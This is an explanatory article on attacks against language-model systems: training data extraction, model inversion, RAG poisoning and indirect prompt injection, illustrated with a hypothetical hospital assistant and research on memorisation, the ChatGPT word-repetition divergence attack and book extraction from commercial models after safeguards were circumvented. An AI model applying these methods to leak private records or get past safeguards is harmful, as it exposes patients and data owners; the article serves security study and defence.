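# Training data extraction, model inversion and RAG poisoning as threats to sensitive data

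## The three attacks and where a language-model system keeps sensitive data

Training data extraction, model inversion and RAG poisoning are attacks on software that runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Extraction makes a model repeat text from its training data. Inversion reconstructs private text from what a model outputs or stores. RAG poisoning plants documents in the collection that a system consults before it answers. Attackers can often use channels that the owner intentionally opened, such as a chat window or a shared folder, so sensitive data can be leaked or corrupted without anything that looks like a break-in.

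A hospital could build an assistant to answer its doctors' questions by training a general-purpose model further on several years of its own discharge letters and connecting it to a store of treatment guidelines, pharmacy lists and recent patient letters. Patient data would then end up in the model's weights, prompts and their logs, embeddings, the document store and the answers, reaching each by a different route.

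### How the assistant produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. After "The patient takes 5 mg of", a model might give "warfarin" a probability of 0.2, "prednisolone" 0.1 and "gravel" practically nothing (the figures are invented). The software picks one token, either the likeliest or by a weighted draw, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

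P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The weights are the numbers inside the model, often billions of them, that determine these probabilities. Training adjusts them to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in example text. Pretraining does this on a very large general corpus, and fine-tuning continues it on a smaller, often private dataset, here the discharge letters.

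The hospital fine-tunes the model to teach it local abbreviations and the house style. But the training objective does not separate the style of a letter from the name and diagnosis in it, so training raises the probability of both. When this goes far enough, the model memorises specific training sequences, meaning that its weights encode information about them and it gives them unusually high probability. Researchers test for this, roughly, by giving the model the start of a record and checking whether it completes the rest. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026), a legal analysis of privacy harm, points out that a memorised fact need not exist in the model as a separate, addressable record. The hospital can quickly delete a letter from its archive but has no comparable way to delete it from the weights.

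The weights also stop changing when training ends, so this morning's letter is not in them. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Facebook's AI research team introduced in 2020, gets round this: the system looks up documents and puts them in the model's input before it answers. The documents it can retrieve form its knowledge base. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a review of 152 papers, describe the workflow in roughly these steps:

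1. The software cuts each document into chunks. Large chunks bury the relevant sentence among others, and very small ones break up its meaning.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents the text, so that similar texts lie close together.
3. A vector database stores the embeddings, with an index that leads back to the original text.
4. When a doctor asks "Can Mrs Adler take ibuprofen?", the software embeds the question too, and the database returns the closest entries. A second model, the reranker, may then re-order these candidates more carefully.
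5. The software joins the best chunks and the question into one prompt, and the language model continues that prompt token by token.

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖), where q is the embedding of the question and d is the embedding of a chunk. It equals 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The measure does not take into account whether a chunk is true or who wrote it. The model also has no separate channel for retrieved text, so it receives the guideline, the patient's letter and the doctor's question as one sequence of tokens.

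After the system answers one question, Mrs Adler's data is in several places. The knowledge base holds her letter in plain text, and the vector database holds embeddings of its chunks, which look like noise to a human reader but carry much of the meaning. The prompt contains the chunks the search returned, as does any prompt log that the hospital or its supplier keeps. The answer repeats some of this on a screen. If an older letter about her was in the fine-tuning set, the weights may also hold a trace of it.

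Hiding the assembled prompt from doctors is weak protection. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, advises developers to assume that users could discover such hidden context and to keep passwords out of it. Some chatbots also have a memory feature that saves what a user typed and inserts it into later conversations. KC and colleagues distinguish this from memorisation because an operator can find and remove a saved note.

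### What each attack does

Training data extraction means getting a model to output memorised training text, verbatim or nearly so. In the best-known demonstration, recounted by KC and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues generated text in bulk from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and selected the passages it had probably memorised. They recovered hundreds of verbatim passages, including names and contact details. An attacker who already has part of a record can target it directly by prompting the model with that part, because a model is more likely to complete a memorised text when it gets more of the beginning. In the hospital, such an attacker could be anyone with a login and the opening lines of a letter.

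To extract training data, an attacker has to pick out the text that the model has probably memorized from everything it generates. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) explicitly describes this step as a form of another attack, membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in the training data. Membership inference reveals less than extraction, since the attacker must already hold the record and learns only whether it was probably in the training data. Even that can be harmful for a hospital, because if the training data consisted of patient letters, anyone whose record was in it was a patient.

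Differential privacy is the defence that addresses this question head-on. It puts a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can change the trained model. For a training procedure M, any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible resulting models, it requires

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. With ε = 0.1, Mrs Adler's letter can make any outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely, leaving δ aside. With ε = 8 the factor is nearly 3,000, so the words "differentially private" promise little until someone states the ε. The protection also tends to make the model less accurate.

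Model inversion reconstructs private inputs or training records from a model's outputs, internal states, gradients or embeddings. (Internal states are the numbers a model computes between input and output, and gradients are the corrections that training computes from its examples.) The idea comes from outside language modelling. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of ten reconstruction attacks on image models, credits Fredrikson and colleagues with the first model inversion attack. Their method picks a class the model recognises, starts from an initial image and adjusts it step by step until the model assigns that class a high probability. Other researchers objected that this recovers only a typical member of the class, not an actual training image, and the objection still matters when someone claims to have "inverted" a model. In the hospital assistant, the most obvious target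 is the vector database. An attacker with a stolen copy can try to reconstruct the words of Mrs Adler's letter from its embeddings.

RAG poisoning means adding or changing documents in a knowledge base so that retrieval gives the model content the attacker chose. It does not alter the model's weights. According to Mu and colleagues, a planted text must be close enough to the target question for the retriever to return it among the top results, and it must then override the answer the model would otherwise have given. For example, a false dosage guideline does harm only if the retriever returns it and the model follows it.

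A planted document can also carry instructions instead of false facts. This is called indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions are hidden in content the model reads rather than typed by the user. It can succeed because commands and reference material reach the model in the same sequence of tokens.

Experiments on these attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attack's stated goal. The rate depends on that goal, so a poisoning study that counts a success whenever the planted text is retrieved will report a higher rate than one that requires the system to give the intended wrong answer.

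Extraction, membership inference and inversion harm confidentiality by revealing sensitive data, but they don't make the assistant's answers worse. Basic RAG poisoning harms integrity by making answers false, without exposing patient records. Poisoning with hidden instructions can harm both, for instance if a planted page leads the assistant to include another patient's details in its reply. It is not obvious which harm is worse for a hospital, because a leaked diagnosis cannot be taken back and a wrong dose can kill someone.

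### Two meanings of "model inversion"

Researchers mostly distinguish inversion from extraction. Wang and Luan, for example, list model inversion, membership inference and training data extraction as separate attacks. Security pages can use the terms more loosely. Command Code's *OWASP top 10 for LLMs* describes an attacker who queries a model repeatedly and pieces together proprietary information, and calls this both "model extraction" and a model inversion attack. Wang and Luan instead use "model extraction" to mean copying a model through its answers. OWASP's own 2025 text, which the page *OWASP LLM02* reproduces, also applies "inversion attacks" broadly, to attackers who "extract sensitive information or reconstruct inputs".

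From here on, training data extraction means getting a model to recite its training text, even if a vendor calls it something else. Model inversion means reconstructing data from outputs, internal states, gradients or embeddings. The distinction matters because removing patient letters from the fine-tuning set would stop the model from reciting them but would not protect the data in a stolen vector database.

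### What the attacker needs and what stays behind

The table splits model inversion by its starting point, because the access it takes varies so much.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker obtains | Where traces remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data extraction | Chat is enough; a programming interface (API) that returns token probabilities helps to tell memorised text from invented text | Training text, verbatim or nearly so | Chat or API logs, which contain the leaked text itself |
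| Membership inference | A candidate record, and usually an API with probabilities | A probable yes or no about that record | API logs, as queries that look unremarkable one by one |
| Model inversion from outputs | Chat or an API with probabilities, often with many queries | An approximate input or record, or facts about a person | Chat or API logs |
| Model inversion from internal states or gradients | The weights, or a position inside the computing or training process | Inputs or training records, sometimes only a typical example | Server access logs; none at the hospital if the attacker works on a copy |
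| Model inversion from embeddings | Stolen vectors, and usually the embedding model or a similar one | The text of chunks, in whole or in part | Database access logs, at the moment of the theft only |
| RAG poisoning | Write access to documents that the system indexes, directly or through an outside source that it imports | False answers to chosen questions; with hidden instructions, sometimes private data | The planted document, its edit history, retrieval logs and the answers |

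The traces these attacks leave differ in strength as evidence. Extraction leaves the repeated text, which KC and colleagues observe makes it easy to classify legally as a disclosure. Membership inference leaves statistics, and an inferred health condition is hard to tell apart from a model's ordinary ability to generalise. The entries that mention logs apply only if the logs were kept. Prompt logs contain a lot of patient data, so a hospital has a good privacy reason to delete them early, even though this removes evidence of an attack.

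### Perimeter controls

Most organisations' defences are instead perimeter controls, which inspect traffic crossing the edge of the network. A firewall allows or blocks connections based on their addresses, ports and protocols. A URL filter checks the web addresses that staff try to open against lists of dangerous or forbidden sites, and a mail filter checks senders, links and attachments in much the same way. Intrusion detection software raises an alert when traffic matches the pattern of a known attack or differs sharply from normal. Data-loss prevention (DLP) software searches outgoing content for sensitive patterns or labelled files. A British hospital might have a DLP rule for ten-digit numbers that pass the check-digit test of an NHS number, and another for any file labelled "confidential".

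All of these tools depend on a suspicious destination, a recognisable pattern or a label, and an ordinary question to an approved assistant has none of these. If the hospital hosts the assistant itself, the question, the retrieval and the answer may never leave its network.

### The NIST and OWASP classifications

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, which has a 2025 edition. KC and colleagues note that it includes privacy attacks based on memorisation and on the reconstruction of training data, which covers extraction and most of inversion. NIST classifies attacks on generative systems by whether the attacker aims to disrupt availability, violate integrity, compromise privacy or enable misuse. RAG poisoning is therefore an integrity attack when it plants a false guideline and a privacy attack when it plants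 instructions that make the system leak records.

Security teams are more likely to use OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications. OWASP (2026) dates the current edition to 3 August 2026. SC Media gives the first five risks, in order, as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency (an AI system with more permissions or autonomy than it needs), supply chain risks, and data and model poisoning. The sixth to tenth are unbounded consumption (an attacker running up the victim's computing costs), misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling.

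Training data extraction falls under the second entry in OWASP's list, LLM02:2026. The previous edition's entry, *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, lists health records among the data at risk. Embedding inversion falls under vector and embedding weaknesses (LLM09:2026). According to SC Media, that category covers poisoned retrieval results and, where several customers share a system, inferences about other customers' documents. RAG poisoning has no entry of its own. It falls under LLM09:2026, and also under prompt injection (LLM01:2026) when the planted document contains instructions. The chunks that the software pastes into the hospital's prompts fall under hidden context exposure (LLM08:2026).

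An entry's rank also doesn't measure how often the attack happens. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, explains that a vote among practitioners carries three-quarters of the weight and a set of 7,714 recorded incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, carries one quarter. The vote and the incidents agreed fully on sensitive information disclosure. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to what Invicti quotes as a "defense effect", in which security teams work hard against prompt injection and fewer clean exploits reach the public databases. That may well be right, though unnoticed injections would produce the same low count.

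## How a model memorises text and how extraction is proved

Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each next token in the example text. It does this by reducing a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability. The penalty is near zero when the probability is close to one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Learning general patterns removes most of the penalty on the hospital's discharge letters. For example, "contact" is likely to follow "Please do not hesitate to" in any letter. A patient's phone number has no such pattern. If each digit is one token, a model that has learned only that digits come next can give each one a probability of about 0.1, so a particular seven-digit number has a probability of about one in ten million. The penalty on those digits can fall much further only if the weights encode that number in that place.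 Training on the letter once moves the weights slightly in this direction, and enough further copies of the letter or passes over the data give the number the unusually high probability that defines memorisation.

### Model size, repetition and prompt length

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured memorisation in GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion weights. Its training corpus, the Pile, is public and contains 825 GB of books, web pages and code. The researchers prompted a model with all but the last 50 tokens of passages from the Pile and let it continue by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. A passage counted as extractable only if the model produced the last 50 tokens exactly. Those 50 tokens averaged 127 characters, well over the length of a typical English sentence.

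Models reproduced more of the passages when the model was larger, the passage appeared more often in the training data, or the prompt was longer. A tenfold larger model reproduced 19 percentage points more of the passages. Models rarely reproduced passages that the Pile contained only a few times, but the rate climbed steeply for passages with hundreds of copies. The 6-billion-weight model completed 33% of the passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt. Each relationship was roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of a factor added about the same number of percentage points. These percentages describe a sample that the researchers weighted towards repeated text. For the Pile as a whole, they estimated that the 6-billion-weight model had memorised at least 1%.

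Later work mostly agrees. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) reports experiments on small models trained under controlled conditions. Deeper models and models trained on more duplicated data memorised more, while a larger training set reduced memorisation overall. The last finding is bad news for a hospital, because a few years of its letters make a tiny dataset compared with the Pile.

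Larger models also leak more personal details. In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) took 500 Pile documents that contain a real email address or phone number. He prompted models from Pythia, another open family trained on the Pile, with the text just before the address or number and drew 32 continuations for each document. A document counted as leaked only if the model produced the exact address or number and did not also produce it after an unrelated prompt. The share of documents leaked rose from 5.6% for a model with 410 million weights to 16.6% for one with 6.9 billion. Leaks were about three times as common in code as in prose, though the rate for prose still reached 12.1% in the largest model. However, *Shared Path* (2025), a study of multilingual models, found the size trend in models built like GPT-3 but reported reduced memorisation in the large version of mT5, which has a different architecture.

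Experiments on removing duplicates from training data have given different results. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes one that trained a 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 from scratch on a web corpus with and without its duplicates. When the models wrote without a prompt, those trained on the deduplicated versions produced about a tenth as much memorised text. Maricato detected no reduction in leaked identifiers when the training corpus was deduplicated. The two experiments measured different things, since unprompted output mostly exposes heavily repeated text, while a targeted prompt can extract a string that occurs once or twice. Deduplication may also miss copies that differ slightly. *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Shilov and colleagues in which approximate copies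 were enough to cause memorisation.

To test the effect of repetition in a setting close to the hospital's, Zhao and colleagues planted invented medicine names in synthetic patient records, in 1 to 64 copies each, and fine-tuned models on those records. More copies generally meant more leakage. Text repeats in real letters too, because doctors often copy a patient's medication list from one letter to the next.

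### The probability of a whole passage

Greedy decoding gives one fixed continuation per prompt. Chatbots usually pick each token by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can produce a different continuation each time, and a user can ask again. Extraction is therefore measured by the probability that the model generates a particular continuation, here of 50 tokens, after a given prompt. As with a whole text, this is the product of the token probabilities, p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀, but each one now also depends on the prompt.

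The probability of generating a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences per token become very large over a whole passage. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, a 50-token passage appears in full in 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 60% of attempts. At 0.9 per token, it appears about once in 194 attempts. At 0.5, it appears less than once in a quadrillion attempts, even though 0.5 seems a high probability for each correct token.

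The standard extraction test prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of a training example (the prefix), has it continue by choosing the most likely token at each step, and checks whether the output matches the next 50 tokens (the suffix). Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) showed in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that this test can miss memorised text. In one example, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model matched the first 36 tokens of the suffix, but the correct next token was only its second choice, and the rest of the output drifted away from the original. When each token was instead sampled from the 40 most likely, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the complete suffix, or about one in six attempts.

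Hayes and colleagues therefore ask how many attempts an attacker needs. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. To reach a success probability of c, the attacker needs

n ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

For the passage whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9, the chance p of generating it in one attempt is about 0.005, so a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 580 attempts. Testers can calculate p without making those attempts by running the model once over the true passage and multiplying the probabilities it gives the correct tokens. Hayes and colleagues confirmed that the formula matches actual sampling on 250 passages, with 1,000 generated continuations each.

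On 10,000 messages from the Enron email archive, which is part of the Pile, the greedy test found 1.3% extractable from the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia. With enough random attempts, the figure rose to 9.04%. For the 12-billion-weight version it rose from 3.07% to 16.07%, so the greedy test missed more in the larger model. The greedy test can also overstate the risk. An attacker who wants an even chance of success against the smaller model needs more than 17 attempts per email before the extraction rate reaches the greedy 1.3%, so a strict limit on queries does offer some protection. Pythia with 1 billion weights had a higher extraction rate than GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion under greedy decoding, but a lower one under repeated sampling.

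Hayes and colleagues set no standard number of attempts or success probability, because the tolerable risk depends on the data. An attacker seeking a card number can check each guess elsewhere, so one correct guess among many wrong ones is enough.

### Matches without memorisation

A match between a model's output and its training data is evidence of memorisation, but it can have other causes. Any competent model can continue a count from 1 to 100 or finish a stock phrase. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an intentionally silly experiment, in which an instruction-following version of OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, was given Wikipedia passages and asked to repeat them. It reproduced 70.1% of passages from its training data exactly, and 70.6% of passages written after its training data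 ended.

A less contrived method has the same flaw. Schwarzschild and colleagues had proposed in 2024 to search by computer for an odd string of tokens that makes a model output a target sentence, and to call the sentence memorised if the string is shorter than the sentence. With a slightly relaxed version of this method, Cooper and colleagues got Llama 2 13B to produce a well-known quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also got it to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training. (The string for Brunson contained several words of the remark itself, which the method does not forbid.)

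Two 2025 papers cited by Cooper and colleagues, one by Liu and colleagues and the other by Morris and colleagues, argue more broadly from such cases that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation, because models can complete text verbatim that was not in their training data. This is a serious objection for anyone who has to prove a leak, because if it is right, a sentence in a model's output does not by itself prove that the sentence was in the training data.

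Cooper and colleagues reply that neither paper removed near-copies of training text from the passages it treated as new, so some of the supposed counterexamples may be ordinary memorisation. They also think the conclusion goes too far. A model can in principle generate almost any string, so the useful evidence is how much more probable the training text is than similar text the model cannot have memorised. Earlier studies made rough versions of this comparison. Carlini and colleagues ran their Pile passages through GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on different web text, and it completed about 6% of them, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Hayes and colleagues compared Enron emails with spam from 2007 that the models had not trained on. But spam is different from office correspondence, and neither comparison gave a rule for when a probability is high enough.

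### The matched comparison and the conformal test

Cooper and colleagues turn the check into such a rule with a conformal test, a statistical method that judges a score by its rank among comparable scores. For Wikipedia it works like this:

1. The testers fix the procedure before they see any results: the model, the prompts, the way of choosing tokens and the score, which is the generation probability of the suffix. They also choose a false-positive rate, say 0.1%. This is how often they accept calling a passage memorised when it was not in the training data.
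2. They collect controls, meaning passages from the same source in the same format and length that the model cannot have memorised. Here these were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2024, after OLMo 2's training cutoff of December 2023.
3. They score every control and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
4. They multiply the false-positive rate by the number of controls plus one and round down. This gives 0.001 × 5,001 ≈ 5, so the fifth-highest control score becomes the threshold.
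5. They score each passage under test in exactly the same way and call it memorised only if it scores strictly above the threshold.

In step 4, if the passage under test was not in the training data and came from the same kind of source as the controls, its score is one more draw from the same pool. It is therefore equally likely to land at any rank among the 5,001 scores, and the chance that it lands in the top five is 5/5,001, or about 0.1%. This requires no assumption about how the model works or the shape of the score distribution.

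Greedy decoding gives only two possible scores, match or no match, so testers cannot choose the false-positive rate, but they can measure it. With 10-token suffixes, OLMo 2 32B completed 7.54% of 5,000 training passages exactly, and the false-positive rate measured on the controls was 1.84%. Predictability alone could therefore account for about 24% of the apparent extractions, though testers cannot tell from these rates which ones. With 50-token suffixes, the model completed only 0.74% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate fell to 0.04%.

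The same pattern holds for generation probability. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a 10-token suffix must have a probability above 0.95 to count as memorised, because many ordinary 10-token continuations are nearly certain. For a 50-token suffix, the threshold is about 0.000009. After subtracting the false-positive rate, Cooper and colleagues found 1.06% of the training passages memorised on the 10-token test and 2.64% on the 50-token test. A high extraction rate based on short matches without controls can therefore be weak evidence of memorisation.

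The controls also help to account for model size, because a larger model might reproduce more text simply by being a better predictor. Measured against controls, memorisation still rose from 2.74% in the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 to 3.68% in the 13-billion one. The 32-billion version memorised about the same amount as the 13-billion one at this strict setting, 3.70%, but more at looser settings.

The guarantee depends on how closely the controls match the passages under test. If the controls are less predictable than the tested text, the threshold is too low and the test produces false claims of memorisation. Training text among the controls raises the threshold and hides real memorisation. Twelve of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls contained older text, and removing them raised the measured rate at the strictest setting from 0.44% to 3.06%. A hospital testing its own assistant could use letters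 written after the fine-tuning date as controls, but would have to leave out any that copy passages from older letters.

### Memorised text that nobody could sample

A single document, such as a novel, has no population to draw from, so Cooper and colleagues used a simpler comparison. They paired books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, with later books by the same authors. *The Hunger Games*, for example, was paired with Suzanne Collins's 2025 prequel. They scored every overlapping 50-token stretch in both books, given the 50 tokens before it. They then removed quotations of older works from the later book and used its highest remaining score, rounded up to a power of ten, as the threshold. This method doesn't guarantee a false-positive rate, because the threshold is based only on the highest score they observed.

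The threshold was 10⁻²⁷ for *The Hunger Games* and 10⁻²¹ for Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*. These numbers are so small because a passage's probability is the product of its token probabilities. A probability of 10⁻²⁷ over 50 tokens means an average of about 0.29 per token, which is good prediction for fiction, where the author could have chosen other words at almost every step. No stretch of the prequel's own prose scored above 10⁻²⁷, even though it has the same author and belongs to the same series. A passage of *The Hunger Games* with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ is therefore at least ten million times as likely as the model's best result on comparable new text.

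By this measure the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*. The result does not depend on borderline cases, because 55.6% and 46.4% still qualified when the researchers raised each threshold 100,000-fold.

An attacker could not get most of that text by sampling. To have a 95% chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, they would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore call text extractably memorised only if it passes the matched comparison and a fixed procedure can reproduce it with near certainty within a realistic number of attempts. With up to 100,000 attempts per passage, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable.

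That budget is an illustration, and attackers can also extract text by methods other than random sampling. Cooper and colleagues also used a form of beam search, which follows many promising continuations in parallel and took about as much computation as 20 samples per passage. It recovered 10.4% of the book word for word, including 1.8% that sampling would not have reached in 100,000 attempts. How much memorised text can be extracted therefore depends on the attacker's method, and can change as methods improve.

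### When extraction fails

A failed extraction is much weaker evidence than a successful one. The conformal test limits false claims of memorisation but not how much memorised text it misses, so a passage below the threshold supports no conclusion in either direction. Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, one of the books in the comparison, was in Llama 3.1's training data, but the researchers found effectively no sign of it. Using extraction to check whether the book was in the training data would have given the wrong answer. Membership inference, an attack that tests for this directly, uses other signals and may succeed where extraction fails.

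A failed extraction does not show that a record is safe. On GPT-Neo, 50-token prompts missed about half of what longer prompts extracted from the same weights. Exact-match tests also miss near-copies, yet leaking a patient letter with two words changed would harm the patient as much as leaking the original. Counting near-copies raises the share of *The Da Vinci Code* extractable within 100,000 attempts from 12.3% to at least 18.7%.

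A model can also reveal a fact without reproducing the text around it. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Sander and colleagues, who found that verbatim memorisation does not necessarily predict whether a model will reveal the same information when asked a question. Zhao and colleagues therefore test for each planted medicine name in two ways, by giving the model the start of the record and by asking which medicine the patient takes. A hospital that tests a model only with the opening lines of its letters could miss facts that the model would reveal in answer to a question. Attacks on deployed chat models have also used prompts unrelated to the text they recovered.

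The hospital has an advantage over an outside attacker because it holds the letters. Carlini and colleagues concluded that a proper audit probably has to prompt the model with its own training data, because no known technique finds all the memorised text without it. If an assistant reveals nothing after being given several hundred correct tokens of each letter, over many attempts, and being asked directly about the patients, that is meaningful evidence of low risk, whereas a few failed tries in the chat window are not. The hospital should check the results for individual letters as well as the average, because a low average can hide a few patients whose details are easy to extract.

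## Extracting pretraining data from deployed models

The hospital can test its assistant with the true opening of every letter it holds, but an outsider with a chat window has no such text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes discoverable from extractable memorisation. Discoverable memorisation is what the standard extraction test measures, and it amounts to roughly 1% of the training data for many models. Extractable memorisation is the training text that someone without the training data can obtain with any prompt. For a while, extractable memorisation appeared to be extremely small.

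### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on GPT-2. The researchers ranked the model's output by several signs of memorisation and looked up the best candidates on the web by hand. They confirmed about 600 memorised passages, which Nasr and colleagues put at 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data. The count was low partly because a person had to check each candidate.

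Nasr and colleagues suspected that the attack had produced far more memorised text than anyone could verify. They repeated it on nine open models with public training data, prompting each with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia until it had generated a billion tokens. They then automatically searched the training data for every run of 50 or more tokens that the model had copied word for word. They chose 50 because, apart from direct quotations, news articles newer than the training data shared at most 25 consecutive tokens with it. Each model yielded between about 365,000 and 2.9 million distinct 50-token strings. GPT-2 yielded about 166,000, although they had to check its output against a substitute collection of web text. A long copied passage contains many such strings, so this number is not directly comparable with the 600 passages, but the original attack had clearly extracted much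 more memorised text than its inventors could show.

A short test can also rank models wrongly. Pythia 1.4B at first produced new memorised strings faster than GPT-Neo 6B, but it then began to repeat earlier strings, and the larger model turned out to have memorised more.

ChatGPT seemed to be an exception. OpenAI had put it through alignment. This further training turns a base model, which simply continues text, into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. A chat service also wraps the user's input in a conversation, so the model starts a reply instead of continuing the user's text. When Nasr and colleagues tried their random prompts on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, only 0.02% of 50 million output tokens belonged to copied passages, compared with at least 0.85% for a related OpenAI model without the chat format.

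They then found that asking the model to repeat a single word indefinitely could push it out of its chat style. After hundreds of repetitions it often drifted into other text, a behaviour they called divergence. Most of this text was nonsense, but some was copied from the training data, and the model emitted memorised text about 150 times as often as in normal use. With $200 of queries they collected more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Extrapolating from GPT-Neo, they guessed that a bigger budget might recover about a gigabyte of training data.

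OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so Nasr and colleagues matched its model's output against nine terabytes of public web text. This automatic check missed some leaks, and when they searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found nearly twice as many copies. They could confirm a leak only if the same text was public somewhere, which matters for judging how sensitive the leaks were.

Nasr and colleagues found the flaw on 11 July 2023, reported it to OpenAI on 30 August and published after waiting 90 days. Other researchers had noticed the odd behaviour in early August without realising that the output was training data. The method did not work on any other commercial model the team tested, and later researchers describe it as an attack on earlier versions of ChatGPT.

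### Uncertainty before a leak

Why repetition should release training text was unclear in 2023. Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, looked for a signal in the model's predictions just before a leak. They measured entropy, the standard measure of how undecided the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary and p is that token's probability. Entropy is 0 bits when the model is certain of the next token, and 10 bits when it is split evenly between 1,024 candidates.

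Ko and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 500 different repetition prompts, and it stopped repeating in 78% of cases. When memorised text followed, it came after a sustained run of high-entropy predictions. Entropy sometimes rose before nonsense too, but typically less and for a shorter time. They claim only that leaks seem not to happen without high entropy, not that high entropy is enough to cause one. A plausible explanation is that memorised passages are among the few continuations that the weights favour strongly whatever came before, so a model with nothing useful in its context can start reproducing one.

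To test the link, researchers used a computer search to find inputs that keep the model uncertain. With no knowledge of the training data, they extracted memorised text from Llama 2 at rates of up to 22.2%. The instruction-following versions of Llama were more resistant. After fine-tuning to weaken their alignment, the rates reached 18.8% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 10.6% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, compared with 2.8% and 1.0% for an earlier fine-tuning attack. The search needs access to the model's weights, so an outsider cannot run it directly on a closed chatbot. It is more useful to a developer auditing a model, because it does not depend on finding the right word to repeat by chance.

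### Whole books from four commercial models

The ChatGPT attack recovered scattered passages that the attacker could not choose, whereas *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) targeted particular books. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, the researchers tried to extract thirteen books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, all commercial services with their providers' safeguards in place. Eleven of the books were in copyright in the United States. The researchers mostly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised heavily, which made extraction more likely to succeed.

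The first phase tested whether extraction was feasible. The researchers took the first sentence or two of a book, gave the model the beginning of that text and asked for the rest. A model passed if its reply contained an unbroken run of words covering at least 60% of the missing part. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text when asked, but the researchers first had to circumvent safeguards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

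In the second phase they asked the model over and over to continue, without supplying any more of the book. They stopped when the model refused, wrote a closing phrase such as "THE END", ran into a server error or used up the query budget. The whole output then went through a comparison with the real book:

1. Find the runs of words that match exactly and come in the same order in both texts.
2. Join runs separated by at most two words, and discard anything still shorter than 20 words.
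3. Join the remaining passages if at most ten words separate them, and discard anything shorter than 100 words.
4. Add up the matching words in the passages that are left and divide by the number of words in the book.

The resulting measure, near-verbatim recall, allows for an occasional changed word, but it counts only long passages and ignores text reproduced out of order, so it tends to understate how much the model reproduced. Passages must be at least 100 words long to serve as proof that the text was in the training data, because none of the four companies discloses that data and a shorter match could be a coincidence. As a further check, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and all four failed the first phase.

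The highest figures for one book, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, came from these runs:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

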